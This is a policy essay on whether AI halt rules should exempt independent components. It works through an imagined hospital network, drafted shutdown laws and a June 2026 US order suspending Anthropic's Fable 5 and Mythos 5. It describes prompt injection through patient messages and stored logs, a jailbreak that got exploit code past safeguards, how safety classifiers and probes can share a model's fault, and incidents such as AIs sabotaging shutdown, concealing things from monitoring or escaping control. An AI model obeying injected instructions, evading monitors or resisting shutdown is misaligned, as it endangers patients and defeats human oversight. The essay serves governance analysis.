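# When mandatory halt rules for AI systems should exempt independent components

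## What a halt order stops and what makes a component independent

A halt rule is a law, order or binding commitment that obliges someone to pause, restrict or shut down an AI system under stated conditions. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. In July, Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would require large developers to keep the technical means of stopping their models.

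An AI system in daily use has many components, meaning parts that someone can name and switch on or off separately. A fault in one is not always a reason to switch off the rest. Some people would still halt the whole system, because nobody can be sure in an emergency how far the fault extends. Others would exempt components that work independently of the faulty one. A third group cares more about a component's purpose than its independence, and would keep running whatever prevents harm, such as monitoring or alarms.

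### A hospital network under a halt order

In an imaginary hospital network, nurses type a patient's symptoms into a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models on the market, and get advice on triage, or how urgently the patient needs care. The network rents this model from a developer over the internet. The system also has five other components.

The dose check is a small model that the network trained separately, on its own prescription records. It compares each prescription with the patient's weight, kidney function and other drugs, and warns the pharmacist when the dose looks wrong. The safety classifier is another small model that screens the frontier model's incoming requests and its answers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a real safety classifier. When it detects a risky biology request, the system sends that request to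 a less capable model. The log store is a database of every request, answer and action. The scheduling tool is ordinary software that sends lists of patients and staff to the frontier model, receives a plan and writes it into the appointment book. A fallback is a backup system, an earlier model version or a manual procedure that takes over when a component stops. The network's fallback for triage is an older model from the same developer.

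These scenarios are plausible. Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI market heats up* lists the triage of patient messages among the uses of Anthropic's healthcare product. KPMG's *Unlocking AI impact on care delivery*, the consultancy's account of its own work with Anthropic, describes a system that schedules chemotherapy with the help of Anthropic's model Claude.

Suppose investigators suspect that the frontier model sometimes carries out instructions that outsiders hide in a patient's message, an attack security researchers call prompt injection. If the model is ordered to halt, which of the other five components must stop with it?

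### The kinds of halt

Whether to exempt a component depends first on what "halt" means. A full shutdown stops every part of the covered system, including models derived from it. A partial halt stops only named parts, capabilities, users or activities.

Stopping inference prevents the trained model from producing answers for anyone, so the nurses lose their triage advice and the scheduling tool's calls fail. Ending user access has the same effect on the ward, but the developer can still run the model internally, which matters if the danger lies in what the model does there. The effect on users also depends on how access is cut off. The Estonian news site am.ee reported in *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) that after the June order, new sessions in Anthropic's own products moved to another of its models, while requests from outside software to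 the disabled model stopped working. Under the same arrangement, a nurse using a chat window would barely notice the halt, but the scheduling tool would break.

A narrower option is to disable one capability. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a proposal for how developers should respond to incidents, lists measures such as filtering outputs, reducing how much text a model can take in at once, and limiting its use of outside tools. A ban on tool use would cut the scheduling tool off from the frontier model and leave triage advice running. Hidden instructions could no longer change the appointment book, but they could still distort the advice.

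A pause in training does not affect the ward that day, because the hospital uses a model that has already been trained. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) treat training, post-training (later adjustment of a trained model) and inference (running the model) as activities that authorities would need separate means to restrict. They argue that once a dangerous model exists, control has to focus on inference. A pause that covered post-training could even delay the repair if the developer planned to fix the fault by adjusting the model.

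Closing a data centre stops everything that runs there, regardless of function. If the network rents computers for its dose check in the same building, the dose check stops too, whatever its merits. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discuss disconnecting only the relevant parts of a data centre.

Proposals also differ on earlier versions. The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives lists a move to a backup system or an earlier version among the measures that officials should consider. O'Brien and colleagues allow for withdrawing earlier versions as well when it is unclear whether going back would solve the problem. The hospital's older model would stay in service under the first approach but might be withdrawn under the second. The choice depends on whether the older model has the same fault as the newer one, and so on whether it is independent of it.

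### Three senses of independence

People use "independent" for three different properties. Call the halted model A and some other component B.

Operational independence means that B runs without A. This is the easiest property to check, since an engineer can switch A off and see whether B still runs. The dose check and the older model pass this test, the scheduling tool fails it, and the safety classifier's result depends on its design. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that Google DeepMind developed for its Gemini models. Some are probes, small classifiers whose input is the internal state of the monitored model. Probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed those states while answering, but this also means that a probe has no input once the model stops. The alternative in the study is a separate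 language model instructed to judge each request, which uses far more compute but can run on its own.

Causal independence means that B does not share A's fault. A component can run without A and still lack this property. The separate judges that Kramár and colleagues tested were themselves Gemini models, so a weakness common to the family could affect both the judges and the models they judged. Similarly, the hospital's older model runs well without its successor but may follow the same hidden instructions.

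Buying from another company provides less independence than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a public set of multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even across companies and designs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions. Part of that correlation arises because the error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Neither study tested for prompt injection. The studies give reason to suspect common-cause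 failure, in which several parts fail from one shared cause, but they don't show how likely it is in a given pair.

The dose check looks safer on this count because it takes in numbers and drug codes, which leave no place for a hidden sentence. But if the network had used the frontier model to label the prescription records for training the dose check, the dose check could have learned the frontier model's mistakes about doses, even though it was trained separately.

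The remaining sense is that A cannot use B because there is no channel between them. The log store is a difficult case here because text from the frontier model flows into it all day, even though it is a plain database that runs without any model and contains none that could share the fault. A hidden instruction can sit in the log until someone asks another model to summarise the week's records, and that model may then carry it out. Stopping the frontier model prevents new entries but does not remove the old ones.

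Channels can also run through people's accounts. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company withdraws a model and considers keeping it available to a few trusted customers. It decides against this because attackers could break into those customers' accounts and use them to reach the model.

An engineer can often close a channel in minutes by revoking a permission, but can't simply switch off a fault that two models share. The three tests give the following results for the hospital.

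| Component | Runs without the frontier model? | Free of its fault? | Closed to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose check | Yes | Probably | Yes, if it takes data only from the pharmacy system |
| Safety classifier | Only if it is a separate model | Doubtful if it comes from the same family | No: it takes in the frontier model's text |
| Log store | Yes | Yes | No, until staff block new entries and isolate old ones |
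| Scheduling tool | No | Its own code is, its plans are not | No: the model's plans go into the appointment book |
| Older model | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, if it has separate accounts and data |

A fully independent component works without the halted part and is unlikely to share that part's fault or pass it on. Only the dose check comes close to meeting this definition from the start, but the log store can also come close after some work.

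### Independent parts and protective parts

A protective function is one meant to prevent or limit harm, such as monitoring, cooling or firefighting. Whether a component is protective depends on what happens to people when it stops, while its independence depends on its ties to the fault. The dose check is both protective and independent, whereas the safety classifier is protective but has a weak claim to independence. A model that drafts invoices from the hospital's own accounts might be entirely independent without protecting any patient.

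A protective component's value also depends on what else is running. If the order stops the frontier model and nurses go back to paper, the classifier has nothing to screen. But if the older model takes over triage behind the same classifier, switching the classifier off leaves that model unprotected while staff are relying on it.

For the log store, keeping existing records is a separate matter from making new ones. The Australian government's *Statement 41*, a standard for retiring AI systems, requires agencies to retain compliance records while they disable the components dedicated to the retired system. The House bill would likewise require developers to preserve a halted model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and its telemetry (the data on its operation). A copy on a disconnected disk would satisfy either requirement, but the log store has to stay on to record what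 the older model tells nurses over the next week.

### Weighing the harm of running against the harm of stopping

One comparison brings these properties together. Leave a component running if

q × H < S

where q is the chance that the component shares or carries the fault, H is the harm if it does, and S is the harm of stopping it once the fallback is in use. This is an illustration and the numbers that follow are invented. Causal independence and the absence of a channel both lower q. A protective function raises S. Operational independence decides whether there is anything to compare, since a scheduling tool that cannot work without its model does no good by staying on.

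For the dose check, harm can be measured in serious injuries to patients over the whole halt. Suppose that stopping it would lead to 2 injuries and that leaving it on with the fault would lead to 400. Then S = 2 and H = 400, and the dose check should stay on only if q is below 2 ÷ 400, or 0.5%. Better preparation for a halt lowers this threshold, which weakens the case for exempting any component. Suppose the network's fallback is to have pharmacists recheck every high-risk prescription by hand, and that this cuts S to 0.4. The threshold falls to 0.1%, so a component with a q of 0.3%, which would have stayed on before, should now be turned off.

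q can also change even if the component stays the same. Orders often rest on suspicion, so q is the chance that the frontier model has the fault multiplied by the chance that, if it does, the dose check shares or carries it. If those chances are 10% and 3%, q is 0.3%. If investigators confirm the fault the next morning, q rises to 3%, six times the higher threshold.

Harm on both sides of the comparison is familiar in medicine. *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, from the patient-safety organisation ECRI, ranks chatbot misuse first for 2026 and unpreparedness for a sudden loss of electronic systems second. The ranking does not give values for H or S.

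The comparison is less reliable when H is irreversible. It treats a certain loss of 2 as equal to a one-in-200 chance of losing 400. That is reasonable for someone who faces many such gambles, because the results average out, but much less so for a single decision that can't be repeated. The inequality also leaves out the value of waiting. Staff who stop the dose check can switch it back on tomorrow, when they know more about q, whereas some failures can't be undone. Barnett and colleagues warn that once an AI system has escaped control and spread across many computers, tracking it down could be very difficult or effectively impossible. A cautious official would therefore want q to be well below S ÷ H, though the comparison doesn't determine how far below. Stopping can also cause irreversible harm. O'Brien and colleagues point out that shutting a model down can lead to deaths in some industries,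 and a patient could die of an overdose while the dose check is off.

Not knowing H is an even bigger problem. O'Brien and colleagues describe catastrophic risks from AI as complex and highly uncertain, and estimates of the worst case can easily differ a thousandfold. If S stays at 2 and H ranges from 40 to 40,000, the threshold for q falls from 5% to 0.005%. With q at 0.3%, the dose check stays on under the low estimate of H and goes off under the high one, and further testing of the dose check would not show which estimate is right.

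## What AI halt rules say about parts of a system, and the June 2026 order

None of the main AI halt rules that legislators have drafted exempts independent components. Whether the hospital's dose check could stay on under such a rule depends on how the rule defines the system that has to stop, which partial halts it allows, and whether it requires anyone to consider the harm of stopping.

State Senator Scott Wiener proposed California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. Representative Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, a bill of July 2026, would give the US Secretary of Homeland Security emergency powers. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed NC12, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, as an amendment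 to a cybersecurity bill. A successor amendment followed in the House of Lords, and the BBC reported in September 2026 that the government had refused it. Unlike these proposals, the European Union's AI Act is law.

| Rule | Who decides on a halt | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer | The conditions in the developer's own safety protocol |
| AI Kill Switch Act (introduced) | US Secretary of Homeland Security | A "covered incident": sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from monitoring, loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage |
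| NC12 (refused) | A UK Secretary of State | An AI system contributes to a compromise of computer networks that poses a catastrophic risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | National market surveillance authorities | A system presents a risk and breaks the Act's requirements |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | The Commission finds it necessary to restrict a general-purpose model |

### What has to stop

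SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping any covered model and all "covered model derivatives" that the developer controlled, as well as the training of a covered model. A covered model was, broadly, one that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Its derivatives included exact copies, copies with new tools or altered safeguards, copies combined with other software, and some copies that the developer had fine-tuned, or trained further on additional data.

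In the hospital, this definition would have stopped the frontier model and every other copy the developer ran. The dose check would have stayed on, because the network trained it separately and it is far too small to count as a covered model. The older model would have kept running with the same fault unless the developer shut it down as a covered model in its own right. The definition counts copies made from the halted model as derivatives, but not its predecessors, even if both models learned to follow hidden instructions from the same training data.

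There was also a gap for safety classifiers. A fine-tuned copy of a model counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the rule would have let a classifier stay on if the developer had made it by fine-tuning a copy of the frontier model for less than that, because the classifier was neither a covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative. A court might instead have treated it as a copy combined with other software. The gap matters because a classifier built from the halted model is one of the components most likely to share its fault.

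The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, also sets its scope by cost. It applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such a system. Its definition of an AI system includes software and tools that use AI to operate autonomously, so an order could cover more than the model. The bill doesn't mention derivatives. Whether an order against one model would extend to a smaller model made from it would depend on definitions that the Secretary has to update every year.

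The bill would require developers to have the technical means to stop inference, cut off user access, suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Suspending a pattern of use is the narrowest of these. If investigators found that the hidden instructions arrived only in text that nurses pasted from patients' messages, the Secretary could have the developer block requests containing such text and leave the rest of the triage service running.

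Sobel's NC12 would have let a minister direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre uses or deploys. Nothing in it required the minister to choose the narrower direction when that would be enough, so a minister who wanted certainty could have shut down the whole data centre.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for products and for the models inside them. Article 79 lets a national authority require a company to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system, meaning a product on the market. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, which may be part of thousands of products. How much Article 79 would stop in the hospital depends partly on how the tools were sold. If the network bought the triage advice, classifier and scheduling tool as one product, a withdrawal would probably remove all three. If it bought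 them separately, the authority could require the withdrawal of the triage product alone. A restriction on the model under Article 93 would affect every hospital, bank and school that relied on it.

Australia's standard for retiring government AI systems comes closest to sorting components by their ties to one another. It requires dedicated components to be disabled, which implies that components shared with other systems can stay. This avoids needless damage. For example, if the hospital's payroll software used the same log store as the triage model, the store would be kept when the model was retired. But a shared log store is also a channel through which a fault can spread between systems. The distinction works for a planned retirement because staff have months to look for such channels, but it would be much less safe as a rule for the first night of an emergency.

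### What may keep running

The AI Kill Switch Act exempts only organisations that offer a system purely for personal, academic or non-commercial use. A component of a commercial system can keep running under an order only if the Secretary chooses a narrow measure, and the developer has no right to insist on one.

The bill does point officials towards narrow measures. When writing the rules on shutdown capability, the Secretary must consider a graduated framework that matches the response to the severity and immediacy of the risk. The measures range from slowing the system down or reducing its computing power, to disabling a capability or suspending the system, to shutting it down. They also include switching to a backup or earlier version. However, the Secretary does not have to adopt this framework, and could lawfully require only the four basic capabilities.

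That choice would matter long before an emergency, because engineers have to build and test a separate switch for each capability. A developer with no duty to build such switches may have none when an order arrives. An official who wanted a partial halt could then find that the only working control turns off the whole model.

The bill includes the option of using an earlier version, but it does not require anyone to check whether the hospital's older model has the same fault before it takes over triage. The developer would have to notify users of an order and how it might affect them, but only after the Secretary has issued it. This notice would help the hospital prepare its fallback. The Secretary must then verify through an audit, inspection or similar review that the developer has complied with the order.

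Under NC12, a data centre could not have resumed operations until its operator had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent a recurrence. This condition applied to the whole data centre, so a hospital that only rented computers there would have had to wait for the investigation of someone else's AI system.

The EU rules give a company more chance to propose a narrower remedy. Under Article 79, an authority can accept a correction that brings the system into line with the Act, and must set a deadline of at most 15 working days. A developer might meet that deadline by replacing one faulty component. Under Article 93, the Commission may first open a structured dialogue with the developer and can make the developer's own commitments binding. Both procedures suit a fault that leaves time for discussion but are poorly suited to an attack in progress, although Article 79 also lets national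 authorities impose provisional restrictions when a company fails to act in time.

### Whether harm from stopping counts

SB 1047 had the clearest provision on this point. A developer carrying out a full shutdown would have had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The bill defined this broadly enough to include systems whose loss would badly damage public health, so a large hospital network might have qualified. The duty also applied to the shutdown of "particular covered model derivatives", which gave developers a reason to consider individual parts. But the bill set no rule for what to do when the risk was serious, so a developer could have considered the hospital, shut the model down anyway and still complied.

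The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar factor in a less useful place. The Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules on shutdown capability. The separate clause on emergency orders requires action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. In the earlier comparison, q × H < S, those criteria bear on q and H and leave out S, the harm of stopping. A court might read "proportionate" broadly enough to include S, but an official dealing with a covered incident under way has little reason to.

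The appeal procedure adds to the problem. A developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary then has five days to decide. The order stays in force throughout, and the request counts as refused if the Secretary doesn't respond. A mistaken order could therefore keep a component off for a week before the developer could go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Only the developer can appeal under the bill, even though the hospital would bear most of the harm from losing triage advice.

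The penalties encourage developers to shut down more than they need to. Violating an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. If a developer's lawyers were unsure whether an order covered the safety classifier, the developer would have a strong reason to switch it off. The bill waives penalties for minor violations and technical defects that a developer corrects within 30 days, but few lawyers would rely on that for a component left running on purpose.

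NC12 treated disruption of essential services only as a reason to act, as one of the catastrophic risks that would have allowed a minister to order a shutdown, along with severe harm to human life and damage to national security. Closing a large data centre could also disrupt essential services on a large scale, but Sobel's text did not require the minister to compare the two disruptions. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days. If officials had closed premises or turned off systems themselves, the operator could have asked the High Court to change or cancel the requirements or to award compensation, and harm from the shutdown would have counted at that stage, after the systems were off.

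Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act addresses, at the design stage, the harm that stopping a system can cause. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A safe state is the condition in which a stopped system poses the least danger, which need not be "off". For example, cutting the power to the hospital's scheduling tool halfway through an update could leave half of tomorrow's patients with the wrong appointment. A safer stop would restore the last complete appointment book, make it read-only and print a copy for the staff.

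Hospitals will have to wait for that protection because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14. These duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses that includes emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Articles 79 and 93 have applied since 2 August 2026, but Article 79 has much less force against high-risk systems until the postponed duties begin, because a national authority can act under it only when a system breaks requirements that already apply.

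### The order of 12 June

The only government order so far to halt a leading commercial model was based on export control, the body of law that governs which goods and technology may leave a country, rather than on any of these texts. Developers' pauses later in 2026 were voluntary. The AI Kill Switch Act, had it been in force, would probably not have supported the order, because researchers had found a weakness by testing a model, and the bill excludes structured testing from its definition of a covered incident.

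Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share the same underlying model, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. It released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

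Three days later, at 5:21 pm in Washington, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg (2026) quoted its central sentence, which required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any country or to any "foreign person", wherever located. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies this as an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company confidentially that it now needs a licence. Because Anthropic had no licence, the requirement took effect as an immediate ban.

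The halt then grew in two steps. The regulation the department cited concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the department applied it to all foreign nationals except lawful residents of the United States. The same evening, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Outlook Business reported that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

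More time would have helped only partly. An AI developer can see which account sends a request, but often not which person is using the account. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that companies had built the models into internal tools, autonomous agents and customer services, and that a foreign employee or contractor might use them this way without logging in to Anthropic's platform. Anthropic could have sorted users by nationality only if its customers sorted their own staff and kept doing so.

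A single customer can employ both Americans and foreign nationals. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes an American software company in San Jose whose developers include Canadians working from Canada. A perfect nationality filter would have cut off those developers while keeping the company's American staff online.

An order can exempt a group of users or a part of a system only if someone can separate it from the rest when the halt happens. Anthropic was able to halt the affected models and keep its others running, including Claude Opus 4.8. But it could not separate the affected models' users by nationality, so an order about some users halted those models for all of them.

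### How well the halt matched the fault

The immediate concern was a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and the model wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The suspected fault was in the safeguards around the model, but the order applied to two named models.

Drawing the boundary that way had uneven effects on users of an earlier model, Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that Anthropic had limited this model to about 200 organisations after the model found thousands of software vulnerabilities. Some of them kept their access throughout the halt, including the network company Cisco and the security consultancy Dragos, which both confirmed this. Others lost access, including the EU's cybersecurity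 agency, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*.

| Model | Connection with the reported fault | During the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | The bypass worked on its safeguards | Off for everyone |
| Mythos 5 | Same underlying model, fewer safeguards to bypass | Off for everyone |
| Mythos Preview | Earlier model, also skilled at finding vulnerabilities | On for some early partners |
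| Opus 4.8 | Found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests | On |

If the danger was the ability to find software flaws, the order should also have covered Mythos Preview. If the danger was the bypass, halting Fable 5 alone would have been enough, since Mythos 5 was already available to trusted partners with fewer safeguards. Officials may instead have worried about the new underlying model's abilities as a whole and treated the bypass as a sign that foreign users could reach them. That would explain why the order named Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together, but not why Mythos Preview stayed available, unless its small group of users reassured the government.

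### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick warned in his letter of an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, Karen Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters. He did not explain in the letter which military uses the models made possible. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration also complained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised concerns.

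Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department, was responsible for assessing models. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and argued that a letter of this type did not need their review.

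On the day of the order, Anthropic objected that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. It argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new frontier model releases. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process that was transparent and grounded in technical facts.

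Anthropic's later tests supported a more specific objection, that an attacker could have got the same technique's output from a model that was still on. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, all found the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration of the exploit. If these results are right, the halt did very little to keep that output from attackers. The harm that matters in deciding on a halt is the extra harm from leaving the model running, given what else people can use.

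Anthropic's account is open to question because the company had a large commercial interest in the outcome and chose the tests itself. On 12 June it stated that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities. Three days earlier, Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models at the UK's AI Security Institute, had reported "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak" of Fable 5, according to The Stack. Anthropic maintained at the end of June that nobody had yet found one, but an official who read Davies's message would have had reason to think that more findings would follow the Amazon report.

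The government's account also has a gap. Kessler described the order as based on the government's assessment of the risk, and he named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the place where such assessments happen. But Anthropic stated that researchers from the centre had tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. These statements are hard to reconcile. The centre may have judged the safeguards strong and still found the remaining risk unacceptable, but outsiders can't tell without seeing its assessment.

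The legal basis was doubtful too. Export rules treat the "release" of technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. A user who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code, and Harvard Law Review considers it a stretch to call that a release. The government would probably reply that a rival developer can train its own model on the answers to huge numbers of questions, so access gives away part of the technology. If courts reject that reply, export law would still protect the weights, but the department would have lacked authority to cut off foreign users inside the country. On 18 June the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a congressional letter asking the department to name its legal authorities and say whether it had carried out the required consultation and public notice.

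### The return in stages

The halt ended first for Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, while restrictions on Fable 5 remained. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. In a statement that DW quoted, Anthropic described them as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* cites a report that the list included more than 100 companies and agencies.

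This order of events makes sense if the government cared mainly about who used the models. Mythos 5 is easier to misuse, but the department could check a list of 100 organisations and could not check the public. The exemption also favoured users with a protective function, who run essential services or defend them against attack. It depended on the user's purpose, not on whether any component was independent.

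The letter also allowed the approved organisations' foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff, to use Mythos 5. The halt had been total because Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality, and the company had not announced any new way to do so. The department instead dropped the nationality restriction, at least for users whose employers it trusted. A similar exemption on 12 June might have kept Mythos 5 running for many existing partners, although the department would have needed the list of approved organisations ready beforehand. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

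The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new safety classifier that, by its own figures, blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. The fix replaced one component and sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8, leaving the underlying model unchanged. However, the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

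This does not prove that a partial halt would have been enough on 12 June. The new classifier did not exist then, and the old one was the part under suspicion. Anthropic might have blocked all cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 for two weeks and kept the model available for everything else, but that would have relied on the same kind of classifier to recognise those requests. Lutnick explained the reversal more broadly, saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), so it is unclear how much the new classifier mattered to the decision.

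Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack requires, and how easily others could find the technique. Amazon's finding would presumably score low on the first measure, given Anthropic's tests. The scale could help an official choose between adding a classifier, disabling a capability and shutting down the whole system, but it would not measure the harm of stopping, which the official must also weigh.

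### What the outage cost

Fable 5 was off for about 19 days, and Mythos 5 for two weeks or more depending on the user. Security specialists were the most vocal critics. In an open letter to the administration, more than a hundred executives and experts argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former US deputy national cyber director, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that the halt shortened the limited time companies had to strengthen their systems before attackers made full use of frontier AI.

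Legion LegalTech sued the government on 23 June and called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It argued that AI advances so fast that a company can't regain the competitive ground it loses during a suspension. As a plaintiff, the company had every reason to state this claim as strongly as possible, and Opus 4.8 remained available to it throughout.

The halt also interrupted safety work on the models. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose staff had reported progress against Fable 5's safeguards, lost access while it was still evaluating the models. The order therefore shut out one of the few teams that could have told investigators how serious the weakness was. Exempting official testers would have carried little risk of the models being diverted to a foreign military. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*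 (2026) argues more broadly that such volatile controls undercut global safety and governance. The University of Surrey has published advice that allied countries should negotiate guarantees of access between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts.

Nobody has reliably measured these effects. The critics did not report how many vulnerabilities went unpatched because the models were off, or identify an attack that the models would have prevented. Such a count would be difficult even with full access to company records, because defenders had other tools and some still had Mythos Preview.

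Even a careful measurement showing little harm would be weak evidence about other halts, because Fable 5 had been on the market for three days. Hardly anyone had had time to reorganise their work around it, retire an older system or let staff forget how to manage without it, and close substitutes stayed online. The hospital in the earlier example has relied on its triage model long enough that nurses plan their shifts around it. No government has yet stopped a model like that for 19 days, which would be a much more severe test.

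## The case for halting the whole system

People who call for shutdown powers mostly have a worse emergency in mind than the jailbreak of June 2026. In a debate that month, Alex Sobel, the MP behind NC12, described two such emergencies: AI-driven cyberattacks, and superintelligent AI (far more capable than people at every kind of thinking) running in British data centres. He complained that there was "no big red button to shut down a data centre", according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). ControlAI, the campaign group that worked with him on the amendment, quotes him in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* comparing the harm from superintelligent AI beyond human control to a nuclear strike. Lord Clement-Jones, who proposed the successor amendment in the House of Lords, called the power a "vital safety net", according to TechRadar's *Lords call for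 a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

### What supporters of a halt would leave running

None of them argues that every component must stop in every case. Sobel's amendment would have let a minister stop an AI system and leave its data centre open. His later bill, which ControlAI drew up, aims to prevent the development of superintelligence, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Sobel has also written in support of binding rules on "the most powerful AI", which, like superintelligence, is very different from a hospital's dose check.

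The most detailed proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that believes AI development, on its present course, will probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to advances in AI. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly less than some leading models of 2025 needed. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval, and smaller ones would not. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

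In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose that governments build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI worldwide. They want it to have several levels because a response to human misuse might differ from a response to an AI system that has escaped control.

A strict rule would stop every component of a covered system and keep it off until someone showed that it was safe. None of these proposals goes that far, but their reasoning supports such a rule in an emergency, and anyone who wants an exemption has to address that reasoning.

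### Why stop everything first

Deciding which components to exempt takes time that an emergency may not allow. On the first night, officials might know only that something in the hospital's system has carried out hidden instructions. To find out whether the dose check shares the frontier model's fault, someone has to trace the training data and test both models with hostile inputs, which could take days. Until then, officials who exempt a component are guessing that it doesn't share the fault. Barnett and Scher expect similar trouble on a larger scale, because the computers needed for dangerous AI work also have many ordinary uses.

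Halting the whole system first and then deciding which components to exempt can do comparatively little harm. In the earlier invented example, keeping the dose check off for the whole halt led to 2 injuries. If the halt lasts 20 days and the injuries occur evenly over it, keeping the dose check off for three days of testing would lead to 0.3 injuries on average. The dose check can come back on if it passes.

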